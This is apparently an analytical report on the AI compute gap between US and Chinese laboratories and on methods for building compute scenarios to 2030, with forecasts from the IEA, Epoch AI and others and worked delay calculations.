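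But Horinger is a poor guide to the compute behind Kimi, because the leading Chinese laboratories have done most of their training on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. For Kimi K3, Moonshot reportedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips at two Chinese firms. Neither had enough, so Moonshot had to link servers in separate data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese companies also rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. A laboratory that can assemble enough chips for one large training run may come close to the best models even if its country has far fewer chips overall.

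The American rule of 19 November on overseas data centres will test how much this access matters. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If every release arrived 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and no other company released a better open-weight model in between, doubling the interval to a year would raise the average lag from about five months to eight. That is close to the nine-month upper limit in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). Other Chinese laboratories would release models in some of the gaps between Moonshot's, unless the rule slowed them too.

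Even a clear slowdown in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because either of two simultaneous changes could cause it. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes American laboratories making it harder for Chinese developers to train on American models' answers while the U.S. government restricts access to chips.

### Why the gaps in models are so much smaller

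According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was surprised that closed models had not pulled further ahead, given the differences in compute for training and research.

A lead in compute may not become a lasting lead in models, partly because methods spread. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team built a version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The team's version scored about 80% on a measure where the original scored 90%.

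However, laboratories with a lot of compute can copy too, and open-weight developers' work is especially easy to study. Epoch AI also points out that even a laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if copying could replace research.

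Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. Epoch AI considers this the most convincing way a laboratory with a tenth of the compute might keep up. It guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it.

The savings from distillation vary a lot between skills, and mathematics results alone would overstate them. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97%, but 62% on a science exam where R1 scored 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% on the mathematics benchmark and 34% on the science exam.

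Accounts differ on how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. An official Chinese reply, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says there is no evidence for such accusations. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones.

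Z.ai's experience is better evidence than either side's statements. One of The Business Times' sources says that stronger safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If so, other companies' outputs had helped Z.ai considerably. But in late November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says matches others about three to four times its size. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) explains an earlier model in the series more simply, by saying that Z.ai is very good at this work and has been doing it longer than almost anyone. Z.ai would keep that skill after a crackdown on distillation.

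The choice of benchmark also affects the measured gap. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates that the open-weight lag peaked at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. SemiAnalysis, using different tests, finds that V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, which was then only about seven months old. The LessWrong post puts the smallest gap in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a month after yaroslavvb's widest. R1's release probably explains part of that change, but a planner should not infer a trend from any one of these series.

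Open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Lambert also thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. For a company choosing a model for its own work, the lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests may therefore be a more realistic estimate than three months.

Public comparisons also miss models that laboratories have not released. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model with a lower pretraining loss than its best model in April. If an American laboratory holds a model for three months before release and a Chinese laboratory releases its model immediately, a public lag of three months is an actual lag of six. This hidden lead matters most for AI research and cybersecurity, where a laboratory can use its own model before anyone else has it.

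These explanations make it plausible that having a tenth of its rivals' compute puts a good laboratory months behind them rather than years. Epoch AI still thinks such a laboratory probably cannot compete fully at the frontier, because copying and distillation help it catch up but not get ahead.

### Compute and model scores of individual firms

Compute alone does not decide which firms have the best models. If it did, Google and OpenAI would lead and Moonshot would be far behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores for 23 October 2026 from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a different measure from the Progress Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each.

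Meta is a clearer exception. It is one of the five hyperscalers that own most of the world's AI compute, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro also outscored Meta's new model, Muse Wonder. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points and gave 65 to Claude Fable 5.2, the new model from Anthropic, which owns very little of the hardware it uses. Amazon is also a hyperscaler, but with Ergo it is about three months behind Moonshot.

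So owning a lot of compute is clearly not enough to produce a leading model. Whether more compute usually helps is a separate question, and a handful of firms is too few to answer it. Five firms can be ranked in 120 orders. Five of those orders match the compute ranking exactly or with only two neighbours swapped, so even if compute had no effect on quality, a match that close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With so few firms, one or two out of place is also weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

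The compute figures are also the wrong ones for this comparison, because they include chips that Meta uses for advertising and Amazon rents to customers. The relevant figure is the compute a new model's researchers had in the year or so before release, but hardly any public estimates of it exist. The scores also change quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 points in October, 12 fewer than Fable 5.2 in November, a gap nearly as large as the one between Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder.

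Better models can also lead to more compute. Anthropic's models sold well, and its growing revenue helped pay for much more compute. Someone comparing firms in 2027 might see that a firm has many chips and excellent models, and conclude that the chips came first.

The same problem affects a much larger study, Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov's *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025), which analysed more than five million scientific papers. Papers that used both AI and supercomputers had a 16% chance of introducing a new term that later papers adopted, compared with about 5% for papers that used neither, after adjusting for factors such as the authors' affiliations and past citations. Countries with more supercomputing capacity also published more breakthrough papers of this kind. But the best scientists may simply get access to the best machines, and Bianchini and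 colleagues say their data cannot establish a cause.

### Serving many users

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 shows that a company can nearly match the best models and still be unable to sell its own widely. According to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after the July 2026 launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It published the model's weights, which let other companies run the model on their own chips. Publishing weights can spread a model much faster than its developer could alone, but customers then pay the companies that run it.

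Gaps in revenue are much larger than gaps in model quality. In *The Epoch Brief*, Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu estimate that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. They put annualised revenue at $65 billion for Anthropic, $4 billion for ByteDance and $1 billion for Moonshot. Compute is only part of the reason, because Moonshot also charges half as much per token for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5.

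Low revenue makes it harder to buy compute for the next model. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure, an annual rate of about $40 billion. The same share of Moonshot's revenue would be about $0.6 billion. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-term contest depends more on economics than ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment. He also expects closed laboratories to train models directly on feedback from their users. In that case, a large customer base would improve a laboratory's next model even before the laboratory spent the revenue on chips.

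### Running many agents

For running agents, the quantity of compute may matter even more. *The Epoch Brief* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could support 30 to 60 million agents at a time on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. A company using DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore run several times as many agents as a rival that has ten times as many chips but uses Claude Fable 5. But DeepSeek V4 Pro is open-weight, so the rival could switch to it and run ten times as many agents as the smaller company.

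The value of those extra agents depends on the task. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, and a computer can check the answer. Ten attempts then have about a 10% chance of producing a solution and eighty have about a 55% chance, so an eightfold compute lead is very valuable. If each attempt has a 50% chance, ten are almost certain to produce a solution and another seventy add almost nothing. If the model cannot solve the problem at all, more agents won't help, and the advantage goes to whoever has the better model.

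Searching software for flaws and trying out ideas for new AI methods resemble the first of these cases. Once agents do much of a laboratory's research, the number of agents the laboratory can run will also affect how fast its next model improves. Epoch AI expects this effect to become important within a few years, and thinks it could widen the gap between models even if the gap in compute stays the same.

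## How to build a set of compute scenarios

Chip supply, demand and access together determine whether a gap between two laboratories or two countries widens. Estimating them separately can produce an impossible future, such as one in which a single laboratory uses more chips than exist. Building scenarios in a fixed order helps catch such errors. The planner first specifies the decision and its date, lists everything that could affect it, and separates what is nearly certain from what is not. The planner then chooses a few uncertainties to combine, writes a path for each combination, attaches numbers and checks that they fit together.

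Scenario planners have no agreed way to choose the combinations. Companies began using scenarios in the 1960s, but *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) was the first published catalogue of the techniques.

### From the decision to the uncertainties

The decision determines which drivers matter. Suppose a software company has to decide by March 2027 whether to rent 5,000 chips for three years from January 2028. Its scenarios should run to the end of 2030, when the rental ends, and cover the market rent of chips, the price its customers will pay and the chance that the supplier delivers late. China's share of world compute hardly matters to this company unless it sells there. A ministry planning a power line for data centres needs scenarios that estimate power demand in gigawatts rather than chip rents, and they should run well into the 2030s because the line will last for decades.

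The list of drivers can be long at first. Supply drivers include memory, advanced packaging, lithography machines, grid connections and construction times. Demand depends on how many people use AI, the length of the tasks they give to agents, how efficient the methods are and how much investors will spend. Access depends on contracts, who designs their own chips, and what the US and Chinese governments allow.

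Some of these drivers will be nearly the same in every scenario. Pierre Wack, who led the scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, calls them "predetermined elements" (*Scenarios*, 1985), meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict that the water will be high in towns downstream several days later.

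Memory supply in 2027 is close to predetermined, because factories started now will open too late to add to it. Demand is less certain. Samsung has already sold all its high-bandwidth memory for that year, but buyers order more than they need during a shortage. Wack warns that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning, and treating orders as a measure of demand would be an error of observation.

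### Why a two-by-two matrix leaves out an uncertainty

Many planners choose two uncertainties, give each two outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations. Wack's team at Shell's French company did this in 1970, using the supply of natural gas and the French government's regulation of oil. This produced "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions" that did not help managers decide anything.

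A two-by-two matrix also has too few dimensions for compute, which has three main uncertainties: how fast the supply of hardware grows, how fast demand for it grows, and whether anyone who can pay may buy it. If the planner leaves out access, a hyperscaler and a Chinese start-up without a licence face the same future. Leaving out demand makes slow growth in supply always look like a shortage, even when customers have lost interest. Merging supply and demand into a single measure of scarcity keeps access in the matrix but hides the cause of a shortage. The cause matters because a company can probably raise its prices if chips are short because its customers want more AI, but may not be able to if a factory has stopped.

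Morphological analysis keeps all three uncertainties. The planner lists the possible states of each, writes out every combination and removes those whose states cannot coexist. Two states each for supply, demand and access give eight combinations. Adding chip rents, which can rise, fall or stay steady, makes 24. But supply and demand largely determine rents, so only eight of the 24 remain. The table shows the four pairings of supply and demand, each of which can occur with open sales or restricted access.

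| Hardware supply | Demand for compute | Chip rents |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fast | Grows fast | Roughly steady |
| Grows fast | Grows slowly | Fall (glut) |
| Grows slowly | Grows fast | Rise (shortage) |
| Grows slowly | Grows slowly | Roughly steady |

Better methods affect this table through demand, which they can reduce or, if the rebound in use is strong enough, increase.

Eight scenarios are too many for most managers to keep in mind. Shell presented six in 1972, and Wack later called that number "far too many". A practical set has a baseline with fast growth in both supply and demand, a glut, a shortage, and a future with restricted access. This set leaves out slow growth in both supply and demand. A chipmaker would suffer badly in that future, so it should add that scenario and drop the one that matters least to its decision.

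The LessWrong post *Scenario planning* cites a common guideline that no scenario should be ten or more times as likely as another. By that rule, a planner who gives a long blockade of Taiwan a 2% chance should test the plan against it separately from the main scenarios. A blockade could still be the most damaging event of the decade, but including it as one of four equal scenarios would give a 2% risk a quarter of the managers' attention.

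Cross-impact analysis deals with the links between uncertainties by using probabilities. Experts estimate how likely each event is, then how that estimate would change if another event happened. Suppose a planner gives a memory shortage in 2028 a 50% chance and new export restrictions a 40% chance, but would raise the second figure to 60% if the shortage happened. The chance of new restrictions without a shortage, *x*, then has to satisfy

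0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5*x* = 0.4

so *x* is 20%. Both events happen together with a probability of 30%, compared with 20% if they were independent. This is a good way to expose contradictory beliefs, but the number of estimates grows quickly. Ten events already require 90 judgments about pairs, most of them guesses.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed, starts from a plan. A computer calculates how the plan performs under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and analysts look for the conditions that the failures share. Those conditions become the scenario. For example, the company discussed earlier rents chips at a fixed $2.20 an hour, has $1.00 in other costs and charges customers $4.00. It loses money whenever its selling price falls by more than 20%, whatever chips then cost on the market. It therefore needs a scenario about a price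 war, which either a chip glut or a competitor's more efficient model could cause. A matrix based on chip supply could easily miss the second cause.

Morphological analysis is the best starting point for three linked uncertainties because it keeps all three and can be done by hand. Robust decision making is better when the organisation already has a specific plan and a reliable way to calculate the plan's results. Cross-impact analysis is worth the effort only for the few pairs of events that could change the decision. None of these methods explains why a future would come about, which was the part Shell found hardest.

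### Writing a path that managers believe

Shell's top managers also did nothing with the first full set of scenarios, which varied economic growth and oil taxes. Wack's team then studied what each oil-producing government wanted. Saudi Arabia was about to earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would gain by leaving oil in the ground. Iran could expect its reserves to fall relative to its output, so it would want higher prices instead of higher production. Limits on oil production, which had seemed one possibility among several, now looked nearly certain.

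The same question is useful for compute. Memory makers earn record profits while supply is short, so they have reason to expand cautiously. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress built its nine chip-export scenarios mainly around what Washington would allow. A planner who had asked what each government wanted would have included at least one scenario in which Washington approved chip sales but Beijing refused them, as happened in 2026.

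Wack's team also wrote out what would have to happen for oil supply to keep up with demand, as many Shell managers expected. Explorers would have to find very large reserves in every region at once, producing countries would have to use up their oil to suit their customers, and nothing could go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity. The team called this the "three-miracles" scenario.

Many people in AI assume that compute will keep growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become almost 2 billion five years later. If computing per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, power capacity would have to grow from today's 30 gigawatts to about 790. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's EUV lithography machines could make enough AI chips to use at most 780 to 870 gigawatts, so the machines would have to make almost nothing else. Memory makers would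 also have to keep pace. Even at half load, these data centres would use nearly 3,500 terawatt-hours a year, more than three times what the IEA projects for all data centres in 2030.

Some managers accepted that a crisis was coming but not that it was close, so the team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the crisis arrived five or fifteen years late. The team used these to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The main disagreement about the memory shortage is also about timing, so the company considering 5,000 chips could add a scenario in which the shortage ends just before its contract starts.

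Even so, at most a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Many of the other managers were persuaded only when the oil embargo began in October 1973. Wack's account is the most famous evidence for scenario planning, but it comes from a participant and covers a single company in a single crisis.

### Attaching numbers and finding combinations that fail

Each path needs yearly values for a few quantities. For most buyers of compute, these are the world's stock of chips, the hourly rent, the cost of a typical task and the share of supply they can get. Each year's stock must equal the previous year's plus new chips minus retired ones, all shares must add up to 100%, and the power that data centres draw must match the chips in them.

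A scenario that combines a long shortage with falling chip rents fails the check, because owners have no reason to lower rents while buyers are competing for too few chips. A long shortage with falling costs per task passes, since the two occurred together in 2026.

Calculating a company's share of the world's compute can reveal other errors. Suppose a scenario has OpenAI's compute growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, while tighter supply limits growth in the world's stock to 1.5-fold a year. OpenAI had about 11% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Its share would rise to 29% after one year and 78% after two, and in the third year it would need twice as much compute as exists. Either OpenAI's growth would have to slow or the shortage would have to end. A scenario is also inconsistent if memory makers keep their 2026 profit margins during a glut, since those margins come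 from scarcity.

To find the bottleneck in compute supply, a planner has to compare how much of each input is available, as well as how fast each is growing. In a Stanford course's teaching calculator, usable compute grows only as fast as the slowest-growing of four inputs. By default, chip production grows 45% a year, interconnect 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy 15%, so usable compute grows 15% a year. The calculator's designers call it a toy, and the rule is useful for learning how inputs depend on each other. But a slow-growing input does not limit supply while there is plenty of it. If the world had three times as much power as its chips needed, and power grew 15% a year while chips grew 45%, power would run short only after 4.7 years.

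### The IEA's four cases

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025) includes a set of cases for the electricity use of all the world's data centres, which was about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. The Base Case starts from the industry's projections of server shipments. The page doesn't give a Base Case total for 2035, but the Lift-Off figure implies that it is nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours.

| Case | What differs from the Base Case | Electricity use in 2035 (terawatt-hours) |
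|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, more resilient supply chain, faster building | Over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | More efficient software, hardware and buildings | About 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chain | About 700 |

High Efficiency is close to a pure sensitivity test, because it changes efficiency and holds the demand for AI services fixed. It therefore leaves out any rebound in demand. The other two are fuller scenarios, but Lift-Off combines fast demand with fast supply, and Headwinds combines slow demand with slow supply. The set has no glut, and no shortage caused by strong demand. That may not matter to a grid planner, who mainly needs to know how many data centres will open, but a company buying chips would miss the two futures that affect its costs most.

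A demand-driven shortage has since begun. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) reports the memory shortage and says that the largest technology companies' capital spending is expected to rise by about 75% this year.

The IEA's central projection has held up so far. Data centres' electricity use rose 17% in 2025, in line with what the IEA expected, and its projection for 2030 has risen only from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a commentary by a reviewer of the 2025 report, the IEA significantly revised only the Lift-Off Case, which it lowered in the near term because physical limits make very fast building less likely.

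The IEA's range may still be too narrow. After ten years, data centres use 2.4 times as much electricity in its highest case as in its lowest. But at half load, the capacity in Europe 2031's default scenario would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours for AI alone in 2031, nearly as much as the IEA's Lift-Off Case projects for all data centres four years later. A planner who treated the IEA's cases as the limits would rule out a scenario that another organisation uses as its default.

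### Epoch AI's three scenarios for large models

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) was written for a different decision. Some regulators apply rules to any model trained with more than a set number of operations, and they need to know how many models those rules will cover. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or set a new record.

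The calculation starts with the largest training run of each year. Its size depends on the money spent on hardware, the compute each dollar buys and the length of the run. Epoch AI then assigns smaller amounts of compute to the year's other models, following the pattern since 2010, and counts how many exceed the threshold. Three of the six inputs differ between scenarios.

| 2030 values | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
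|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest training run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The other three inputs are computing per dollar, run length and the historical spread of model sizes. They have the same probability ranges in every scenario and produce an 80% interval around each result, so readers can see how much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenario and how much from ordinary measurement error. Epoch AI chose the inputs that vary between scenarios partly because they are easy to interpret. The spread of model sizes affects the count more than investment does, but few people could say what a different spread would mean.

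Epoch AI also checked how much total power each scenario implied. The first versions required an implausible amount of power in 2030, so the team halved the cost of the largest run in the aggressive scenario, from about $2 trillion, and cut it by a third in the median scenario, from roughly $300 billion.

The aggressive scenario probably needs to be reduced again. It still requires about 700 gigawatts for training alone, which is most of what the world's EUV machines could supply by 2031 if they made only AI chips. If AI got half of the machines' output and training used half of that, training would have about 200 gigawatts. With the same number of models and power proportional to spending, the largest run could then cost about $290 billion.

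Epoch AI did not vary algorithmic progress across its three scenarios because it found little evidence of how progress affects investment. This omission mattered in 2026, when Anthropic advanced the frontier with some models that took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In the conservative scenario, training runs stay small because AI disappoints investors, and no scenario combines small runs with rapid progress and booming investment.

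### What experiments show about scenarios and judgment

Experiments have had mixed results on whether scenario planning reduces overconfidence (giving ranges that are too narrow), as its supporters often say it does. In Schoemaker (1993), MBA students gave wider confidence ranges after using scenarios, but there was no control group. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek that had a control group, psychology students who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts of matters such as the world population in fifty years. According to a note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning*, Schoemaker also found that asking people to give reasons for extreme outcomes could narrow their ranges, because they did not believe their own reasons.

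The best evidence on experts comes from American freight transport. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied three workshops where executives and officials assessed real investments in roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. Each expert gave a recommendation beforehand, spent a morning on one scenario and then heard the results from the other scenarios. At an ocean port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgments, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%.

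The experts' judgments moved in the direction the scenario suggested. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the investment, compared with 47% across all investments. Experts who had been certain from the start changed about 36% of their judgments, while the others changed about 70%. In the third workshop, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50%.

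That last result is the most relevant to compute, where buyers often have to choose between a long contract and the freedom to wait. But these workshops had no control group either, because the agencies were using them for real planning. Some experts would have changed their answers after a day of discussion even without scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the new judgments were better, since nobody will know for decades which investments paid off.

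*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described in another way. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although the students rated that quality themselves.

Scenarios can also make forecasts worse. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) gave 68 business students charts of past demand for six products and asked them to forecast the next week. Demand varied randomly around 125 units. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. Their forecasts missed the true average by 23 to 24 units, compared with 17 for students who saw only the charts and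 11 for a standard computer program.

The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest data point and discounted the other. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario made the rise look like a trend. The scenarios did not reduce the students' overconfidence either. Their answers implied that demand typically varied by about 5 or 6 units, when the true figure was 12.5 for some products and 25 for others. This was a short-term task with very brief scenarios, so it is weak evidence about strategic planning. But anyone who reads a shortage scenario just after memory prices have risen fivefold faces the same temptation to believe it because it matches the latest data.

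The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem among political experts. When he asked them to work through detailed scenarios, they gave too much probability to too many of them, so that the total came to well over 100%. Open-minded, self-critical experts, whom he called "foxes", were more prone to this than "hedgehogs" with one big theory, apparently because foxes found it easier to imagine how each future could come about. Yet foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, according to *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name. They also learned more from surprises. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, by Collins, reports that foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount their earlier estimates required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

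Adding detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a compute scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole path has about a 33% chance. A reader who finds every step convincing will probably estimate a much higher chance.

### Using forecasts to correct the scenarios

Some of these problems have simple remedies. A planning team can write down its probabilities before anyone reads the scenario narratives, include an entry for "none of these", and make them add up to 100%. It can show the long-run average of a price next to the latest figure, so that a recent jump does not decide which scenario seems right. The probability estimates should come from people who did not write the scenarios.

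J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed a more thorough remedy in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article. They would turn each scenario into specific questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities and that events will soon settle. Scenarios help people ask about things they would otherwise overlook, and the forecasts show how seriously to take the answers.

For compute, one question might be whether contract prices for DRAM will be lower in the last quarter of 2027 than a year earlier. Suppose a planner gives a glut a 25% chance, and thinks lower DRAM prices have an 80% chance if a glut is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The overall chance of lower prices is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%. If good forecasters put it at 50%, solving 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.5 gives *p*, the implied chance of a glut, as 50%. Either the planner should double the weight of that scenario, or lower prices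 are weaker evidence of a glut than the planner assumed.

### How wide the ranges should be

Past compute forecasts give some idea of how large the errors can be. CSET warned in 2022 that growth in training compute could not continue at its past rate and might already be slowing. One of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a well-known model from 2012, or about 5.3-fold growth a year. CSET expected training costs, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating many processors to end growth at this rate.

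If the 2020 model was GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, training runs became more than 300 times larger by February 2025, when xAI released the first model that Epoch AI puts above 10²⁶. That is growth of at least 3.4-fold a year. Growth may have slowed somewhat, but in 2026 the leading laboratories' spending on compute was growing three- to fourfold a year. CSET was right about the obstacles but underestimated how much investors would pay to overcome them. Its summary gave no new growth rate or date, so people can still argue about whether the warning was correct.

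Dean (2025), in the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, gave yearly figures that are much easier to score. The forecast dates from April 2025.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | About 20 million bought, 12–16 million running |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Leading laboratory's compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | About 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
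| Power for AI data centres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
| Leading laboratory's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $50 billion | $65 billion before the end of the year (Anthropic) |

The 1.6 million figure comes from applying Dean's growth rate of 3.4-fold a year to his estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2024. The outcomes are also estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. The power figure comes from Europe 2031, which may count some data centres that Dean left out.

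The forecast for the world's stock was accurate partly by luck, because Dean overestimated the starting point and underestimated growth, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, but if the stock tripled in 2025, it must have started below 7 million. Dean expects 40 million by the end of 2026, whereas 2.5-fold growth would give about 50 million.

The growth error is more useful for planning. Actual growth in 2025 was about 1.4 times the forecast. If errors of that size are independent from year to year, they partly cancel, and the typical error after *n* years is a factor of 1.4 raised to the power √*n*, or about 1.6 after two years and 2.1 after five. If the errors are in the same direction every year, they compound to a factor of 1.4ⁿ, or about 2.0 after two years and 5.4 after five.

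One forecast is limited evidence, but it suggests a minimum range for the scenarios. If the baseline for 2030 is 100 units of compute, the lowest scenario should be 50 or less and the highest 200 or more, unless a physical limit such as lithography rules out the top of that range. Planners who need estimates in gigawatts should use a wider range, because they have to estimate both the number of chips and the power each one draws. Dean's power figure was off by a factor of two after only eight months.

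## A worked set of scenarios to 2030

This example runs from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 and compares a leading AI developer with a follower that has less compute. All the growth rates and compute ratios are assumptions, and most are round numbers so that readers can easily redo the calculations with their own.

### The assumptions and a check against physical limits

The scenarios start at the end of 2026 with 50 million H100-equivalents worldwide, assuming the stock grows 2.5-fold this year. Under that assumption, buyers acquire 30 million of them in 2026. The last column of the table shows how fast yearly chip sales would have to grow from 30 million to produce the 2030 stock, if no chips retire.

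| Scenario | Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in compute over four years | Stock at the end of 2030 (million H100-equivalents) | Yearly growth in chip sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2-fold | 4-fold | 16-fold | 800 | 1.9-fold |
| Loosening | 2.5-fold | 8-fold | 39-fold | 1,950 | 2.5-fold |
| Tightening | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold | 250 | 1.2-fold |

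In the baseline, compute grows more slowly than it has in recent years. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The baseline assumes that capacity in gigawatts grows by factors of 1.9, 1.65, 1.4 and 1.25 in successive years from 2027, which is roughly the slowdown Europe 2031 expects. If computing per watt also improves 1.3-fold a year, compute grows about 16-fold in four years, equivalent to doubling every year.

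Fourfold growth in efficiency is slightly above the 3.5-fold growth that Whitfill and colleagues infer from their model. The loosening scenario assumes that AI takes over much of the research, which raises the rate to eightfold. In the tightening scenario, efficiency growth would drop to about 2.25-fold if it slowed in proportion to compute. The scenario uses a threefold rate instead, which assumes that research labour offsets part of the loss.

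The loosening scenario only just passes the physical check, because 2.5-fold growth would use nearly all the output of the world's EUV machines. It becomes plausible if computing per watt improves 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold and AI chips get 70% of the machines' output. The faster efficiency improvement would cut the power needed in 2030 from about 790 gigawatts to 590.

The baseline needs about 320 gigawatts and the tightening scenario about 100. At half load, the two scenarios would use roughly 1,400 and 450 terawatt-hours a year, respectively. The IEA projects 1,000 for all data centres in 2030, so a planner who trusts that projection should give the tightening scenario more weight than the baseline.

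### From a compute ratio to a delay

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower and both use the same methods. Each year, compute grows by a factor *c* and algorithmic efficiency by a factor *a*, so each developer's effective compute grows by a factor *ca*. After *T* years, the follower's effective compute has grown by (*ca*)^*T*. The follower reaches the leader's starting level when that equals *R*, which gives

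*T* = ln *R* ÷ ln(*ca*)

In the baseline, a ratio of 10 to 1 gives ln 10 ÷ ln 8 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months. The next table uses IFP's estimates of 31 to 1 for a chip ban without smuggling and 4 to 1 for limited American sales to China.

| Scenario | Compute ratio | Yearly growth in effective compute | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 to 1 | 8-fold | 13 months |
| Loosening | 10 to 1 | 20-fold | 9 months |
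| Tightening | 10 to 1 | 4.5-fold | 18 months |
| Uneven access, chip ban | 31 to 1 | 8-fold | 20 months |
| Uneven access, limited sales | 4 to 1 | 8-fold | 8 months |
| Tight and uneven | 31 to 1 | 4.5-fold | 27 months |

When progress slows, the delay grows even if the ratio stays the same, because the follower needs the same number of doublings of effective compute and each one takes longer. A ratio of 10 to 1 is about 3.3 doublings. Each doubling takes four months in the baseline, less than three when supply loosens, and five and a half when it tightens.

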